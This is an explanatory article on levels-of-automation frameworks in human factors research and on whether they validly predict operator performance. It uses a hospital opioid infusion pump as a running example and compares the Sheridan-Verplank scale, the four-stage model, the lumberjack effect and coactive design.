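# Levels of automation for dividing work between people and machines: how valid are the frameworks?

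## How levels of automation divide work, and what it means to test them

Levels of automation are scales that rank a system by how much of a task a machine does instead of a person. Engineers use them to plan cockpits, control rooms and medical devices, and regulators use them to sort vehicles and other machines into classes. The scales come from human factors, a field of psychology and engineering that studies how people work with machines. Researchers in the field have disagreed for decades about how much anyone can learn from a system's rank.

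Suppose a hospital infusion pump delivers an opioid to a patient after surgery and measures the patient's breathing and blood oxygen. Too much opioid slows breathing, so someone has to watch the readings and cut the dose in time. A manufacturer could build four versions of this pump. An alerting pump only highlights a breathing rate that has fallen below a limit the nurse has set. A diagnosing pump also combines the breathing rate, oxygen level and recent doses into an assessment, such as "probable over-sedation". A recommending pump also suggests a response, such as halving the dose, but the nurse decides whether to follow it and makes any change herself. An acting pump halves the dose and then notifies her.

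Choosing among these pumps is a problem of function allocation, which means deciding which parts of a task a person does and which a machine does. The motor pushes the fluid in all four versions, so the designer only has to allocate control of the dose. That control involves several functions: noticing, interpreting, choosing an action and carrying it out.

### The Fitts list

De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, trace research on dividing work between people and machines to a report on American air traffic control, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951). In it, Fitts brought together the views of ten psychologists on what future pilots and controllers should do and what they should leave to equipment.

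Fitts and his colleagues judged that people surpassed the machines of the day in six abilities: detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgment. Machines surpassed people in five: responding quickly and applying great force smoothly, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it completely, reasoning deductively (which included computation), and doing many things at once. Some of these judgments rested on measurements, such as the eye's ability to see a match flare 15 miles away on a dark night. The group also cited experiments in which disoriented pilots, suddenly shown their instruments, took 1.55 seconds on average to begin a correction. It described other entries as little better than informed opinion, and warned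 that nobody could foresee what machines engineers would later build.

Taken literally, the list is a rule for designers to automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people. Engineers came to call it MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". De Winter and Dodou defend it as a theory that explains how designers have already allocated work, not as instructions for future designs. Critics object, among other things, to the idea that a designer can reassign a function between person and machine without affecting the rest of the work.

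The chapter around the list contains at least as much that bears on levels of automation. The group described four roles that operators might have in a future control system:

- none at all, because the system is fully automatic;
- monitoring an automatic system and taking over in an emergency;
- performing certain critical functions while machinery does most of the work;
- controlling the traffic themselves, with better displays and computers to help them.

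The monitoring role worried them. People with little to do become bored and inattentive, they argued, and a controller cannot make intelligent decisions in an emergency unless he already understood the traffic picture shortly before it began. They recommended that machines instead monitor people and stop them from, for instance, assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. Their view was contentious even then, and Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee that submitted the report, wrote in his foreword that readers might question such a low opinion of human monitors.

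### Ten levels between manual and automatic

The four roles already form a rough ladder, but a much finer one came out of undersea engineering. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and the arms and sensors they carry. The person and the computer share this work. At their laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, an operator could guide an experimental arm through the motions of taking a nut off a bolt, store the motions as a program, run the program by pressing a button, and take back the controls if something went wrong. Engineers call this supervisory control. The person instructs and watches, and the computer runs the device for short periods under restricted conditions.

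A list with one column for people and one for machines cannot show such an arrangement. Sheridan and Verplank's scale has ten levels. The table paraphrases the restatement that later researchers usually quote, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) gave in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*.

| Level | What the computer does | What remains for the person |
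|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Makes every decision and takes every action |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Chooses an option and carries it out |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses an option and carries it out |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Accepts or rejects it, and acts |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Vetoes in time, or lets the action go ahead |
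| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Learns of the action afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Has to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only when its own program calls for a report | Learns of the action only if a report comes |
| 10 | Selects and carries out everything without regard to the person | Nothing |

Several different things change as the level of automation rises. From level 2 to level 4, the computer offers the person fewer options. At level 5 it acts only if the person consents, while at level 6 it acts unless the person objects. From level 7 to level 9, the computer does the same work, and only its reporting to the person changes.

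The definition of level 1 has also changed between versions. In the wording on Designing Buildings, an online reference for the construction industry, a person at level 1 does the task and then turns it over to the computer to implement. That makes sense for a mechanical arm on the sea bed, which nobody can move by hand. In the later wording, the computer gives no help.

The recommending pump sits at level 4, because it suggests one option and the nurse does the rest. The acting pump sits at level 7. The alerting and diagnosing pumps offer the nurse no options, so both belong at level 1 with a pump that has no sensors, though a nurse would hardly regard the three as the same device. They share a level because the scale deals with decisions, not with how the machine gathers and interprets information beforehand. MITRE's *Automation in Aviation*, a review from an American research organisation,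 reprints the ten levels under their heading from 2000, which calls them levels of automation of "decision and action selection".

### Four stages and the degree of automation

Parasuraman and colleagues dealt with this by adding a second dimension. They divided a task into four stages, modelled on the steps by which a person processes information, and proposed that a designer can automate each of them to a different extent, from fully manual to fully automatic:

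1. Information acquisition: sensing and registering data, and drawing attention to what matters.
2. Information analysis: combining the data into an assessment.
3. Decision and action selection: choosing what to do.
4. Action implementation: doing it.

The stages are partly independent, so a system has four levels of automation, one for each stage. For example, diagnosis can be fully automatic while a physician chooses the treatment unaided, or a physician can make the diagnosis and the system can then choose the treatment automatically.

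The model was meant for design. A designer would take a candidate set of levels and first assess how it would affect people's mental workload, grasp of the situation, tendency to trust the machine too readily, and skills. The designer would then consider secondary criteria, such as how reliable the automation is and how serious its mistakes would be. The paper presenting the model also stated that automation changes human activity rather than simply replacing it, a point that opponents of levels later used against models of this kind.

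*The General Automation Level Allocation (GALA) Framework* (2024), by Ruscio, Metge and colleagues, who work on human factors at Airbus Defence and Space, defines six levels for each of the four stages. At level 0, the operator has no support beyond simple aids such as binoculars or pen and paper. At levels 1 and 2, the operator controls a supporting function, which is simple at level 1 and complex at level 2. At level 3, the machine performs the function under supervision. At level 4, the operator can still follow what the machine does, and at level 5, the function runs entirely apart from the operator. The pumps have the following levels on this scale if the nurse can adjust the limits on which the alerts and diagnoses depend.

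| Pump | Acquisition | Analysis | Selection | Implementation | Level on the ten-level scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerting | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Diagnosing | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Recommending | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Acting | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 7 |

The alerting and diagnosing pumps now have different places, but even this easy case takes some judgment. Ruscio and colleagues put highlighting information under acquisition and triggering alerts under analysis. Under their scheme, if the alerting pump sounded an alarm instead of highlighting a number, part of its work would move from acquisition to analysis. Other researchers class an alert as acquisition because it directs attention.

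Four numbers are hard to compare with a measure of human performance, so researchers who want to relate the two usually collapse the numbers into a single rank, the degree of automation. In *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013), Christopher Wickens, one of the three people who proposed the four-stage model, defines this rank by both how much authority the machine has and how late in the sequence of stages the automation applies. The full definition rests on three postulates. Other things being equal, a higher level within a stage counts as more automation, and so does a later stage. The third follows from these two: a combination of higher levels and a greater number of automated stages also counts as more automation.

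Under these postulates, the pumps have a clear order. The diagnosing pump has everything the alerting pump has plus a later stage, and each pump after it builds on the previous one in the same way. The acting pump also has a higher level of selection than the recommending pump. An experimenter would rank manual control 0 and the pumps 1 to 4.

The ranks are ordinal, so they show which of two systems has more automation but not how much more. For example, they don't show whether the step from diagnosing to recommending is larger than the step from alerting to diagnosing. Some pairs of systems can't be ranked. Ruscio and colleagues classify an arrival manager, a tool that works out the landing sequence for air traffic controllers, at level 3 for acquisition, 5 for analysis, 2 for selection and 0 for implementation. It gets 0 for implementation because the controller still gives the aircrew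 their instructions. A hypothetical rival could have the same levels for acquisition and selection but only level 3 for analysis, and transmit the instructions itself at level 4. The arrival manager would then have the higher level at an earlier stage, and the rival at a later one. Ranking them would require knowing how many levels of analysis equal one level of implementation, and no one has a measure for that. Researchers who rank systems by degree of automation can therefore compare two systems only when a higher level in one is not offset by a later stage in the other.

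### What automation may do to the person

A level of automation describes the machine, but researchers care about it because they expect it to affect the person. They have a handful of standard measures of that effect.

Workload is the demand a task makes on someone's attention and effort. Experimenters measure it with questionnaires, the most familiar being the NASA-TLX, or by giving people a second task and measuring how well they do it. If the nurse with the acting pump answers more calls from other patients than the nurse with the alerting pump, the difference shows how much attention the acting pump has freed.

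Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening in the system, what it means and what will happen next. In the example, the nurse has to notice that the patient's breathing has slowed, understand that the opioid is the likely cause, and predict how the patient will be breathing in ten minutes if the dose stays the same. Some experimenters measure situation awareness directly, by stopping a simulation and asking people about its current state. Others infer it from two kinds of error: errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the machine failed to point it out, and errors of commission, in which they follow the machine's wrong advice. These errors are only loose evidence of poor situation awareness, since a nurse may follow bad advice because she has lost track of the patient, because she is busy, or because her hospital expects it.

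Routine performance is how well the person and the machine do together while the automation works as intended. An experimenter might count how often the nurse and the pump keep the patient's breathing within safe limits. Return-to-manual performance is how well the person does the same task after the automation has stopped working. If the sensor link fails, for example, the acting pump stops adjusting the dose, and the nurse has to read the patient's signs and set the dose herself. Researchers measure both kinds of performance the same way so that they can compare them. Return-to-manual performance covers only a complete breakdown. If the pump keeps running but recommends the wrong dose, the experiment tests whether the nurse catches the mistake.

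The difficulty of taking over a task that one has only been supervising is known as the out-of-the-loop problem. Fitts and his colleagues had already described it without using that name. By the 1980s it affected ordinary jobs, and the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) describes a growing class of operators with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Wickens, in Hancock and colleagues, explains that such people respond badly to a failure because they rely on the machine and check it less, and because they remember actions less well when they did not generate them.

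If an operator can only do a task or watch a machine do it, the out-of-the-loop problem seems to come with any automation. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, started from the more hopeful idea that intermediate levels might keep the operator involved and so preserve situation awareness. On that view, a scale with many steps can help designers as well as classify machines, because a designer can choose a level partly for its effect on the operator, provided that the level has a predictable effect.

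### Four things that "valid" can mean

People who ask whether levels of automation are valid may be asking any of four questions, and a framework can do well on one and badly on another.

A scale has construct validity if it measures a real property that raters can identify consistently. To test this, researchers could give several engineers the same description of the acting pump and see whether they assign it the same level. Ruscio and colleagues, who favour such frameworks, concede that the levels are sometimes so hard to distinguish that even experts have trouble assigning them. They provide a decision tree with prompting questions to help.

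Predictive validity is whether a system's level on the scale predicts how people will perform with it. To test this, researchers would have nurses use the four pumps in a simulator and record their routine performance, workload and situation awareness, then switch the automation off without warning and record how they cope. The scale has predictive validity if the results follow the order of the ranks. This depends partly on construct validity, since a prediction based on a system's level is of little use to people who cannot agree what the level is. But a scale can have construct validity without predictive validity. Raters might agree perfectly on where each pump belongs, even if the nurses perform equally well with all of them.

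External validity is whether a result found in one setting holds in others, such as real workplaces. De Winter and Dodou quote Erik Hollnagel and Pietro Cacciabue, two researchers on human reliability, warning that laboratory studies can show whether a theory makes good predictions but do little to show whether it is about real phenomena. David Kaber, who had helped to build the levels approach, shares this worry. In an exchange with him, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that models based on human information processing may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that the gap between prediction and observation is frustrating.

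Even if a system's level of automation correctly predicts its effects on performance, that is not enough for a designer to choose a level. Suppose that more automation improves routine performance but makes people worse at taking over. Suppose also, with invented figures, that the acting pump prevents 20 more injuries a year in routine use than the recommending pump, but that each breakdown of its automation causes half an extra injury on average because nurses take over late. The acting pump would then lead to 15 fewer injuries a year than the recommending pump in a hospital with 10 breakdowns a year, but 10 more in a hospital with 60. The pumps have the same ranks in both hospitals. To choose between them, a designer needs to know how often the automation fails and how much harm each failure does, which the scale doesn't provide.

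A framework can also be useful to designers without predicting anything. One benefit Ruscio and colleagues list is a common language for the different professions that work on a new system, which may only require that everyone use the words in the same way.

There are three positions on these questions. The first is that levels predict human performance, with routine performance improving and performance after a failure worsening as the degree of automation rises. The second is that levels misdescribe work that people and machines do jointly, and that designers should drop them and study interdependence, the ways in which one party's work relies on, or can be helped by, the other's. The third is that levels are only a vocabulary that engineers, buyers and regulators use to say who does what, like the driving levels that the standards body SAE International defines for cars.

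## The case that levels predict human performance

Researchers who think levels predict human performance expect a system with more automation to do better in routine use but to be harder to take over from. If this pattern is reliable, designers can use it to compare designs before anyone has built them. These researchers don't claim that they can predict from a system's level how many seconds a nurse will need to react when her pump fails.

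Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens turned the idea into a design procedure. Endsley and Kaber ran several of the early experiments. In 2014, the psychologist Linda Onnasch, with Wickens and others, pooled 18 experiments and concluded that the pattern was real.

### Choosing levels with the 2000 model

Parasuraman and colleagues proposed an iterative procedure. The designer first decides which of the four stages to automate and picks a provisional level for each. Suppose the pump manufacturer starts with the acting pump.

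Next, the manufacturer works out what those levels would do to the nurse, in four respects:

- **Workload.** She has fewer doses to adjust, so she has more time for other patients, unless the pump's notifications use up the time it saves.
- **Situation awareness.** She may not know the current dose if the pump changed it while she was in another room.
- **Complacency.** This is the researchers' word for trusting a machine so readily that one stops checking it. A pump that has been right for months gives her little reason to look at the patient's breathing herself.
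- **Skill.** If she rarely sets a dose, she may get worse at it.

If these effects look too harmful, the manufacturer changes the levels and checks again. For instance, it could make the pump recommend a dose and wait for her approval.

A design that passes this check is then judged on the secondary criteria, starting with reliability. The time the pump saves depends on accurate readings, and a sensor that often slips off the patient's finger could take up more of the nurse's time than it saves. The manufacturer also has to consider the consequences of mistakes. A false alert makes the nurse glance at the pump, but an unnecessary cut in the dose leaves a patient in pain, and a missed case of over-sedation can kill. Another criterion is how easily the pump fits in with the hospital's other equipment. If the manufacturer finds problems with any of these, it goes back to the beginning of the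 design process. It might end up fully automating acquisition and analysis and leaving the choice of dose to the nurse, except that the pump stops the infusion by itself if breathing becomes so slow that there is no time to call anyone.

The procedure has no formula for weighing workload against awareness or skill, and the manufacturer has to forecast all of them for a pump that nobody has used yet. The procedure therefore depends heavily on the claim that levels of automation affect people in regular ways. If they don't, the four-part check is still a useful list of possible problems, but the designer has to guess which ones will occur.

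### Why takeover might get worse

The expected pattern is called the lumberjack effect because a taller tree has farther to fall. Its defenders argue that when the acting pump takes over adjusting the dose, the nurse can give more attention to other patients. She therefore looks at this patient less often, and gradually loses track of how the patient is breathing and what the pump has been doing.

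Then the sensor link fails. Slides from SA Technologies, Endsley's company, separate the problem of detecting the failure from that of understanding the system's state. The nurse has to notice that the pump has stopped adjusting the dose, and then find out what dose the patient is getting and whether it is safe. A nurse who had been setting the dose herself would already know most of this.

On this account, the benefit and the harm have the same source, so defenders of levels call it a trade-off and don't expect better engineering simply to remove it. But automation doesn't always have these effects. If the nurse used her spare time to watch the same patient more closely, she might lose no awareness. If the pump needed constant programming and checking, she would have no spare time. Reliability can make the harm worse, because people check a machine less when it hardly ever fails.

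Skills decay more slowly than awareness, over months or years. *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods* (Kaber, 2019) describes how this might happen with cars. Early driver assistance handles frequent, simple hazards, while the driver must still handle harder ones at a moment's notice. As drivers leave the easy cases to the car, they get less practice and may become worse at the cases that only they can handle. Kaber calls it a paradox when drivers lose the skill to handle moderately difficult hazards faster than engineers can automate the response. For a time, driver and car together would then handle those hazards less well than before.

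### Why choosing an action might protect awareness

Attention is only part of the explanation, because a person can watch a machine closely and still understand less than someone who does the task. Defenders of levels connect this with the generation effect, a finding from memory research that people remember words they produced themselves better than words they only read.

Choosing a dose is a similar kind of production. The nurse has to look at the breathing rate, recall how the patient responded to the last dose and predict what a smaller one would do. Those are the components of situation awareness, so she builds it as a by-product of deciding. She is also more likely to remember the dose because she chose it. If the pump recommends a dose, she can approve it without doing most of that thinking, and if the pump acts alone, she may do none of it.

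If the generation effect applies here, moving from the diagnosing pump to the recommending pump should reduce the nurse's awareness more than moving from the alerting pump to the diagnosing one, because the recommending pump is the first that doesn't require the nurse to generate the choice. A hospital worried about breakdowns should then let the pump gather and interpret as much as it can, but keep nurses choosing doses at least some of the time. However, remembering words is very different from managing a patient, and the generation effect alone can't show that the same thing happens in a ward or a cockpit.

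### Endsley and Kiris's navigation experiment

Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested the effect of control more directly. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that uses stored rules to make the kind of decision a specialist would. They compared five conditions, which MITRE defines by what the person and the system each do. The last column of the table below gives the closest match on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

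| Condition | Person | Expert system | Closest of the ten levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Decides and acts | Does nothing | 1 |
| Decision support | Decides and acts | Suggests | 4 |
| Consensual AI | Agrees to the decision | Decides and acts | 5 |
| Monitored AI | Can only veto | Decides and acts | 6 |
| Full automation | Does nothing | Decides and acts | 10 |

The expert system then failed, and the participants had to decide without it. Everyone now had the same task, so the researchers could look for effects of what each person had done before. They measured how long people took to decide after the failure, as well as their situation awareness and workload.

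People who had relied on the automation took longer to decide after it failed, and slower decisions were associated with lower situation awareness. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. MITRE also reports that the percentage of correct responses was highest in the manual condition and lowest under full automation, but it doesn't specify which responses were counted, so the decision times are easier to interpret.

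The participants had no second task to distract them, and their reported workload did not differ reliably between conditions. The nurse whose attention drifts to other patients is therefore a poor model for this result. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, in which people who only received the system's decisions did less of the thinking that produces understanding. That fits the argument about generating choices. But the experiment showed only that low awareness and slow decisions occurred together, not that one caused the other.

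If people perform worse because they lose control, leaving them some control should limit the harm. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-loop performance problems and the use of intermediate levels of automation*, drew that conclusion for control systems such as those in chemical plants. They tested their approach in a simulated control task and reported better performance and safety both in normal operation and when the automation failed.

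The advice to prefer middle levels became popular, but the finding that full automation makes it harder for people to take over is not enough to justify it. If awareness falls by the same amount at every step up the scale, a middle level is a compromise, with part of the benefit and part of the harm. It is clearly the best choice only if the harm grows unevenly. For example, if awareness stays roughly constant up to a certain level and then drops sharply, a designer could automate up to that level and get most of the benefit with little loss of awareness.

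In Endsley and Kaber's later experiment, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, situation awareness tended to be better at higher degrees of automation, which is the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

### Comparing routine gains with rare failures

Even if there is no convenient middle level, a designer can still choose between two systems by comparing their expected costs, which means multiplying the cost of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Take two imaginary systems. System A costs 10 units each time it works and 500 each time it fails. System B, which has more automation, costs 6 and 2,000. The units could be money, delay or injuries, as long as they are the same throughout. If both systems fail with probability *p* on each use, their expected costs per use are:

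- System A: 10(1 − *p*) + 500*p*
- System B: 6(1 − *p*) + 2,000*p*

B saves 4 units whenever the automation works and loses an extra 1,500 whenever it fails. If *p* is the probability of failure, B is better on average when 4(1 − *p*) is greater than 1,500*p*, which is true when *p* is below 4/1,504, or 1 in 376.

| Failure rate | Expected cost of A | Expected cost of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 uses | 10.5 | 8.0 |
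| 1 in 376 uses | 11.3 | 11.3 |
| 1 in 100 uses | 14.9 | 25.9 |

The lumberjack effect predicts the direction of these differences but not their size, which can change which option is better. For example, if better displays or training halved the loss from each of B's failures to 1,000 units, B would be the better choice at any failure rate below 1 in 126.

The calculation also treats the cost of a failure as fixed, although the theory gives a reason to doubt this. Suppose engineers reduce the failure rate of both systems from 1 in 300 to 1 in 600. If each failure still costs 2,000 units, B becomes the better choice. But if the people using B now check it so rarely that each failure costs 4,000 units, the break-even rate moves to 1 in 876, and A is still the better choice. A designer who relied on the cost measured before the improvement would wrongly pick B.

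### Kaber's doubts and Wickens's reply

Two decades after recommending intermediate levels, Kaber reconsidered the whole approach in the opening article of a 2018 special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* lists three of the criticisms he acknowledged: designers should not use some levels at all, levels don't identify who is responsible for the outcome, and they address the wrong design question.

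He also conceded that experiments on levels have given conflicting results. In their reply to the article, *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning quote him as accepting that descriptions of levels matter little for design if nobody can connect them to observed performance. He wanted researchers to develop more detailed, descriptive models. For each level, these would set out what the person does and how performance, workload and awareness are likely to change, in normal operation and when something goes wrong.

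Kaber used SAE's driving levels as his example. At Level 3, the car drives under certain conditions and the person takes over when the car signals. According to EE World, Kaber's version gives the person a larger role, especially in navigating, monitoring the surroundings, and monitoring the system and intervening. A manufacturer could use such a description to ask whether a driver can do those tasks after twenty minutes without touching the wheel.

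Meanwhile, he would keep the existing levels, because they are handy and because researchers have nothing better to give designers. Jamieson and Skraaning reject both reasons. They argue that a model that predicts badly isn't handy, and that the lack of a replacement doesn't make it safe to use in designing a nuclear plant. In their own realistic simulator studies, they had found human factors models of little use for predicting performance. They think the concept of levels is more likely to be at fault than a shortage of data.

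They also see a problem with adding detail. A researcher can give each stage its own levels, then each function of the system, and then let the levels vary with the circumstances. Each addition makes the description more accurate for one system but less general, until it covers only a single arrangement of people and machines. The designer then needs data on that arrangement to predict how people will perform, although levels were meant to allow predictions without such data.

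In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) replied that both simplifying and elaborating the trade-off model could answer some of Kaber's concerns. According to Kaber's summary of the reply, these changes are needed to account for discontinuities in how people respond to levels. A discontinuity would be a point where awareness drops suddenly after changing little over the previous steps. If the drop always came where the machine starts to select actions, a designer could ignore most of the finer distinctions and focus on that boundary. This would improve on a ten-level scale and be easier to test, but it would give up the idea that every step up the scale has a predictable effect.

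Endsley also defended levels in the special issue. Her reply, *Level of automation forms a key aspect of autonomy design*, treats them as one factor among several. According to Kaber, her broader model also includes the machine's interface and how the person interacts with it. Sheridan, who had helped create both the ten levels and the four-stage model, was more pessimistic. EE World quotes him as writing that a science of function allocation "may be an unachievable objective". He expected the design of large systems to remain mostly a matter of experience, art and trial and error.

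By 2019, Kaber recommended levels as one method among many. Early in a project, he would use levels to identify feasible ways of dividing the work and predict their outcomes, and the degree of automation to consider what happens when the automation fails. For the detailed design, he would use his descriptive models, basing their predictions on benchmarks or data from an earlier version of the system. He would then correct the models once the new system was in use. A manufacturer designing its second infusion pump could use records from its first, but one designing an entirely new kind of pump would have to use benchmarks from other devices and assume that nurses would respond to the new pump in the same way.

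## The case for designing around interdependence instead

Kaber wanted to fix levels of automation by describing them in more detail. Other researchers want designers to stop using them. Among the most persistent are Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw, Paul Feltovich and Robert Hoffman of the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, and David Woods of Ohio State University. They argue that ranking a machine by how much it does on its own leaves out how the machine and the people around it rely on each other. They think designers should analyse this interdependence directly because it largely determines whether the whole system works.

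### Six objections to levels

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, make six objections to the ten-level scale, which they call levels of autonomy. They start from Sheridan and Verplank's original table, which is more detailed than the list people usually quote. The table has a column for the person and one for the computer, with arrows between them, and it breaks the interaction into elements: requesting options, getting them, selecting an action, approving it, starting it and telling the person about it.

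The first objection is that the scale mixes two kinds of work. Getting options, selecting one and starting it are parts of the task that one party could do alone, while requesting, approving and telling are teamwork because they need two parties. Suppose the manufacturer changes the recommending pump so that it sets the suggested dose itself once the nurse approves. The move from level 4 to level 5 then combines two changes, because the pump does more of the task and also has to get the nurse's approval. The four-stage model separates some kinds of work, but Johnson and colleagues object that it still leaves out how one party's work relies on the other's.

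They also doubt that a higher level always means more autonomy. A pump that offers the nurse a few doses seems to have less autonomy than one that picks the dose. But if the first pump has filtered out most of the possible doses, and the nurse can't find out which ones, it may have more influence than its level suggests. In the four-stage model, the filtering could count as more automation of an earlier stage, but there might then be no agreed way to rank the two pumps.

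Part of the difficulty is that "autonomy" can mean either self-sufficiency, the ability to do something without help, or self-directedness, freedom from outside control. Johnson and colleagues describe a machine at a slightly modified level 6 that can find options, choose one and act on it unaided, but does so only when a person asks or approves. The machine is fully self-sufficient and not at all self-directed, but a reader couldn't learn either fact from a rating of 6 out of 10.

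The third objection is that a machine's level of automation depends on context, since almost any machine is fully autonomous if the task is small enough. Johnson and colleagues give the example of the Urban Challenge, a competition for driverless cars, in which some entries could follow a road but couldn't deal with traffic. Such a car is fully autonomous if the task is to follow an empty road, but only semi-autonomous if the task is to finish the course. Sheridan and Verplank's title restricted their table to "a single elemental decisive step", but researchers went on to apply it to whole systems. In 2000, Sheridan remarked that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

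Levels also encourage designers to oversimplify, for instance by treating work as a sequence when much of it happens at once. At the modified level 6, the computer tells the person what it is about to do "in plenty of time to stop it". The person must therefore watch and judge while the computer works, and must have a way to stop it. Yet the elements in the table don't include stopping, so a manufacturer who built a pump from that list could leave out the stop button.

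The fifth objection is that levels don't help with teamwork, which Johnson and colleagues expect to be the main challenge as machines become more capable. They distinguish hard interdependence, where one party can't do the work without the other, from soft interdependence, where it can but would do better with help. The acting pump can adjust the dose alone, but it would do better if the nurse could tell it that the patient has just had a sedative. She would do better if it warned her that the patient's breathing had been slowing for an hour. Neither message has to change the pump's level. Johnson and colleagues say this kind of support often separates great teams from good ones, but they base this on their own observations and give no measurements.

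Finally, a designer can't tell from the levels what to build. Parasuraman and colleagues proposed choosing levels by their effects on human performance. Johnson and colleagues agree that those effects matter, but they can't see what the levels add apart from a label. The designer still has to build different versions, try them and compare them.

They use the modified level 6 to show what a more helpful tool would do. Suppose a designer lets the computer go straight from finding options to selecting one, without waiting for the person to ask. On the scale, this might count as progress to a higher level. An analysis of interdependence shows that the person can no longer decide when the selection happens and no longer sees the options. Before building anything, the designer can then consider whether the time saved is worth those losses, or find another way to show the options.

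### The Defense Science Board and the "seven myths"

The critics' view gained official support in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense. The task force reviewed many Defense Department-funded studies of levels and concluded that they were counter-productive because they drew attention to the computer and away from its collaboration with the operator.

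The military services had been using levels as road maps, with the functions needed for each level as milestones. According to the Defense Science Board, this produced brittle designs, which work well in expected conditions and badly in others, and the services needed extra staff to make up for what the machines couldn't do. The board also objected that a vehicle has no single level during a mission, because many functions run at once and the division of work can differ between them and change from moment to moment. For example, a drone might fly between waypoints by itself while a person decides where to point its camera.

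The Board told the department to abandon levels and examine each design from three angles:

- the people whom the automation serves, from the vehicle's operator up to the mission commander;
- the phases of the mission, since the best division of work during take-off may be a poor one later;
- five trade-offs, such as the one between following a plan efficiently and noticing that the plan no longer fits the situation.

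However, the Board still wanted designers to allocate functions explicitly between people and computers, even though it objected to assigning one level to a vehicle for a whole mission. Its conclusions were expert judgments based on a review of programmes and studies, and it didn't compare systems designed with and without levels. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), a briefing by the head of a Defense Department research group, repeated the recommendation to adopt the three-part framework. The advice had evidently reached research managers, but the briefing can't show whether it improved any designs.

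In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) used the Board's report as the starting point for a broader attack. Their second myth is that levels are a useful scientific basis for planning the development of autonomous systems. They quoted the Board at length, restated the six objections from 2011 and added a seventh, that levels aren't centred on people. They argued that if levels were, designers wouldn't need separate reminders to make technology usable and understandable.

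Bradshaw and colleagues' quotation makes the Board's complaint look slightly broader than it was. They left out the Board's remarks that Sheridan had created his levels as a vocabulary for describing an interaction at a given time, and that the road maps failed partly because their makers had misunderstood this purpose. They did keep its statement that people often misinterpret the levels. The two publications aren't independent evidence against levels, since the Board cited earlier work by Woods, who co-wrote the article, to support its claim about brittle designs.

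### Jordan's argument about faulty concepts

Jamieson and Skraaning reach a similar conclusion from the record of research on levels. They quote Jordan's 1963 argument about function allocation that when a discipline reaches a dead end despite hard work, the cause is probably faulty concepts that keep researchers from putting the facts in order, rather than a shortage of facts. Jamieson and Skraaning see no systematic flaw in the experiments' methods, so they suspect that the poor predictions come from the concept of levels.

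Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that designers will get the data these frameworks need. In 1985, Price observed that methods of allocating functions assumed a large store of human performance measurements, which designers could adjust to each new system's conditions. He thought this store would probably never exist, and Jamieson and Skraaning think he has been right so far.

Jordan argues by elimination, so the strength of the argument depends on which alternatives it rules out. Levels might affect performance in ways that experimenters struggle to detect because the interface or the machine's reliability matters more. Endsley's broader model, in which levels are one factor among several, allows for this. Jordan's argument also doesn't favour any particular replacement for levels. Jamieson and Skraaning warn against theories that focus too narrowly on a single idea, such as teamwork. They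 would rather build prototypes, test them in realistic conditions and draw design principles from the results.

They do share the complaint that levels leave designers without guidance. At a 2014 workshop on automating oil drilling, a software architect at the drilling company Schlumberger explained two well-known sets of levels and asked whether anyone found them useful, and nobody said yes. Jamieson and Skraaning worked on plans for highly automated nuclear plants. They needed to know whether operators should deal with many separate automated agents or with one that represents them all, and whether one crew member or the whole crew should communicate with the automation. They found no useful answers in research on levels.

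### How coactive design works

A designer can allocate every function in the plant without answering those questions, because they are about how people and machines work together, not who does what. In the hospital, the manufacturer may have decided that the pump will halve the dose, but it still has to decide how a nurse at the other end of the ward finds out, what information she can enter, and how she can override the pump.

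Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, turned these concerns into a method. The designer's job is to find the hard and soft interdependence in a task and decide which of these relationships to support:

1. Break the task into parts, and list the knowledge, skills, abilities and resources that each part requires.
2. List the ways the team could do each part. For instance, the robot performs it and the operator supports the robot, or the other way round.
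3. Rate each performer as able to do the part, able but not fully reliable, able to contribute but not enough, or unable. Rate each supporter by whether its help would be essential, would make the work more reliable, would make it more efficient, or is impossible.
4. Look for places where one party lacks something the other can provide, where one can make the other more reliable, or where their abilities overlap.
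5. Choose which of these relationships to support, and work out what each party must be able to observe, predict and direct.
6. Build features that meet those requirements, then check how each feature affects the rest of the work.

The check in the last step guards against the substitution myth, the mistaken belief that a machine can take over one function without changing anything else.

In an invented example, a robot has to open a door in a damaged building while a remote operator watches through its camera. The connection delays everything by half a second. The table shows one arrangement, in which the robot performs and the operator supports.

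| Part of the task | Robot as performer | Operator as supporter |
|---|---|---|
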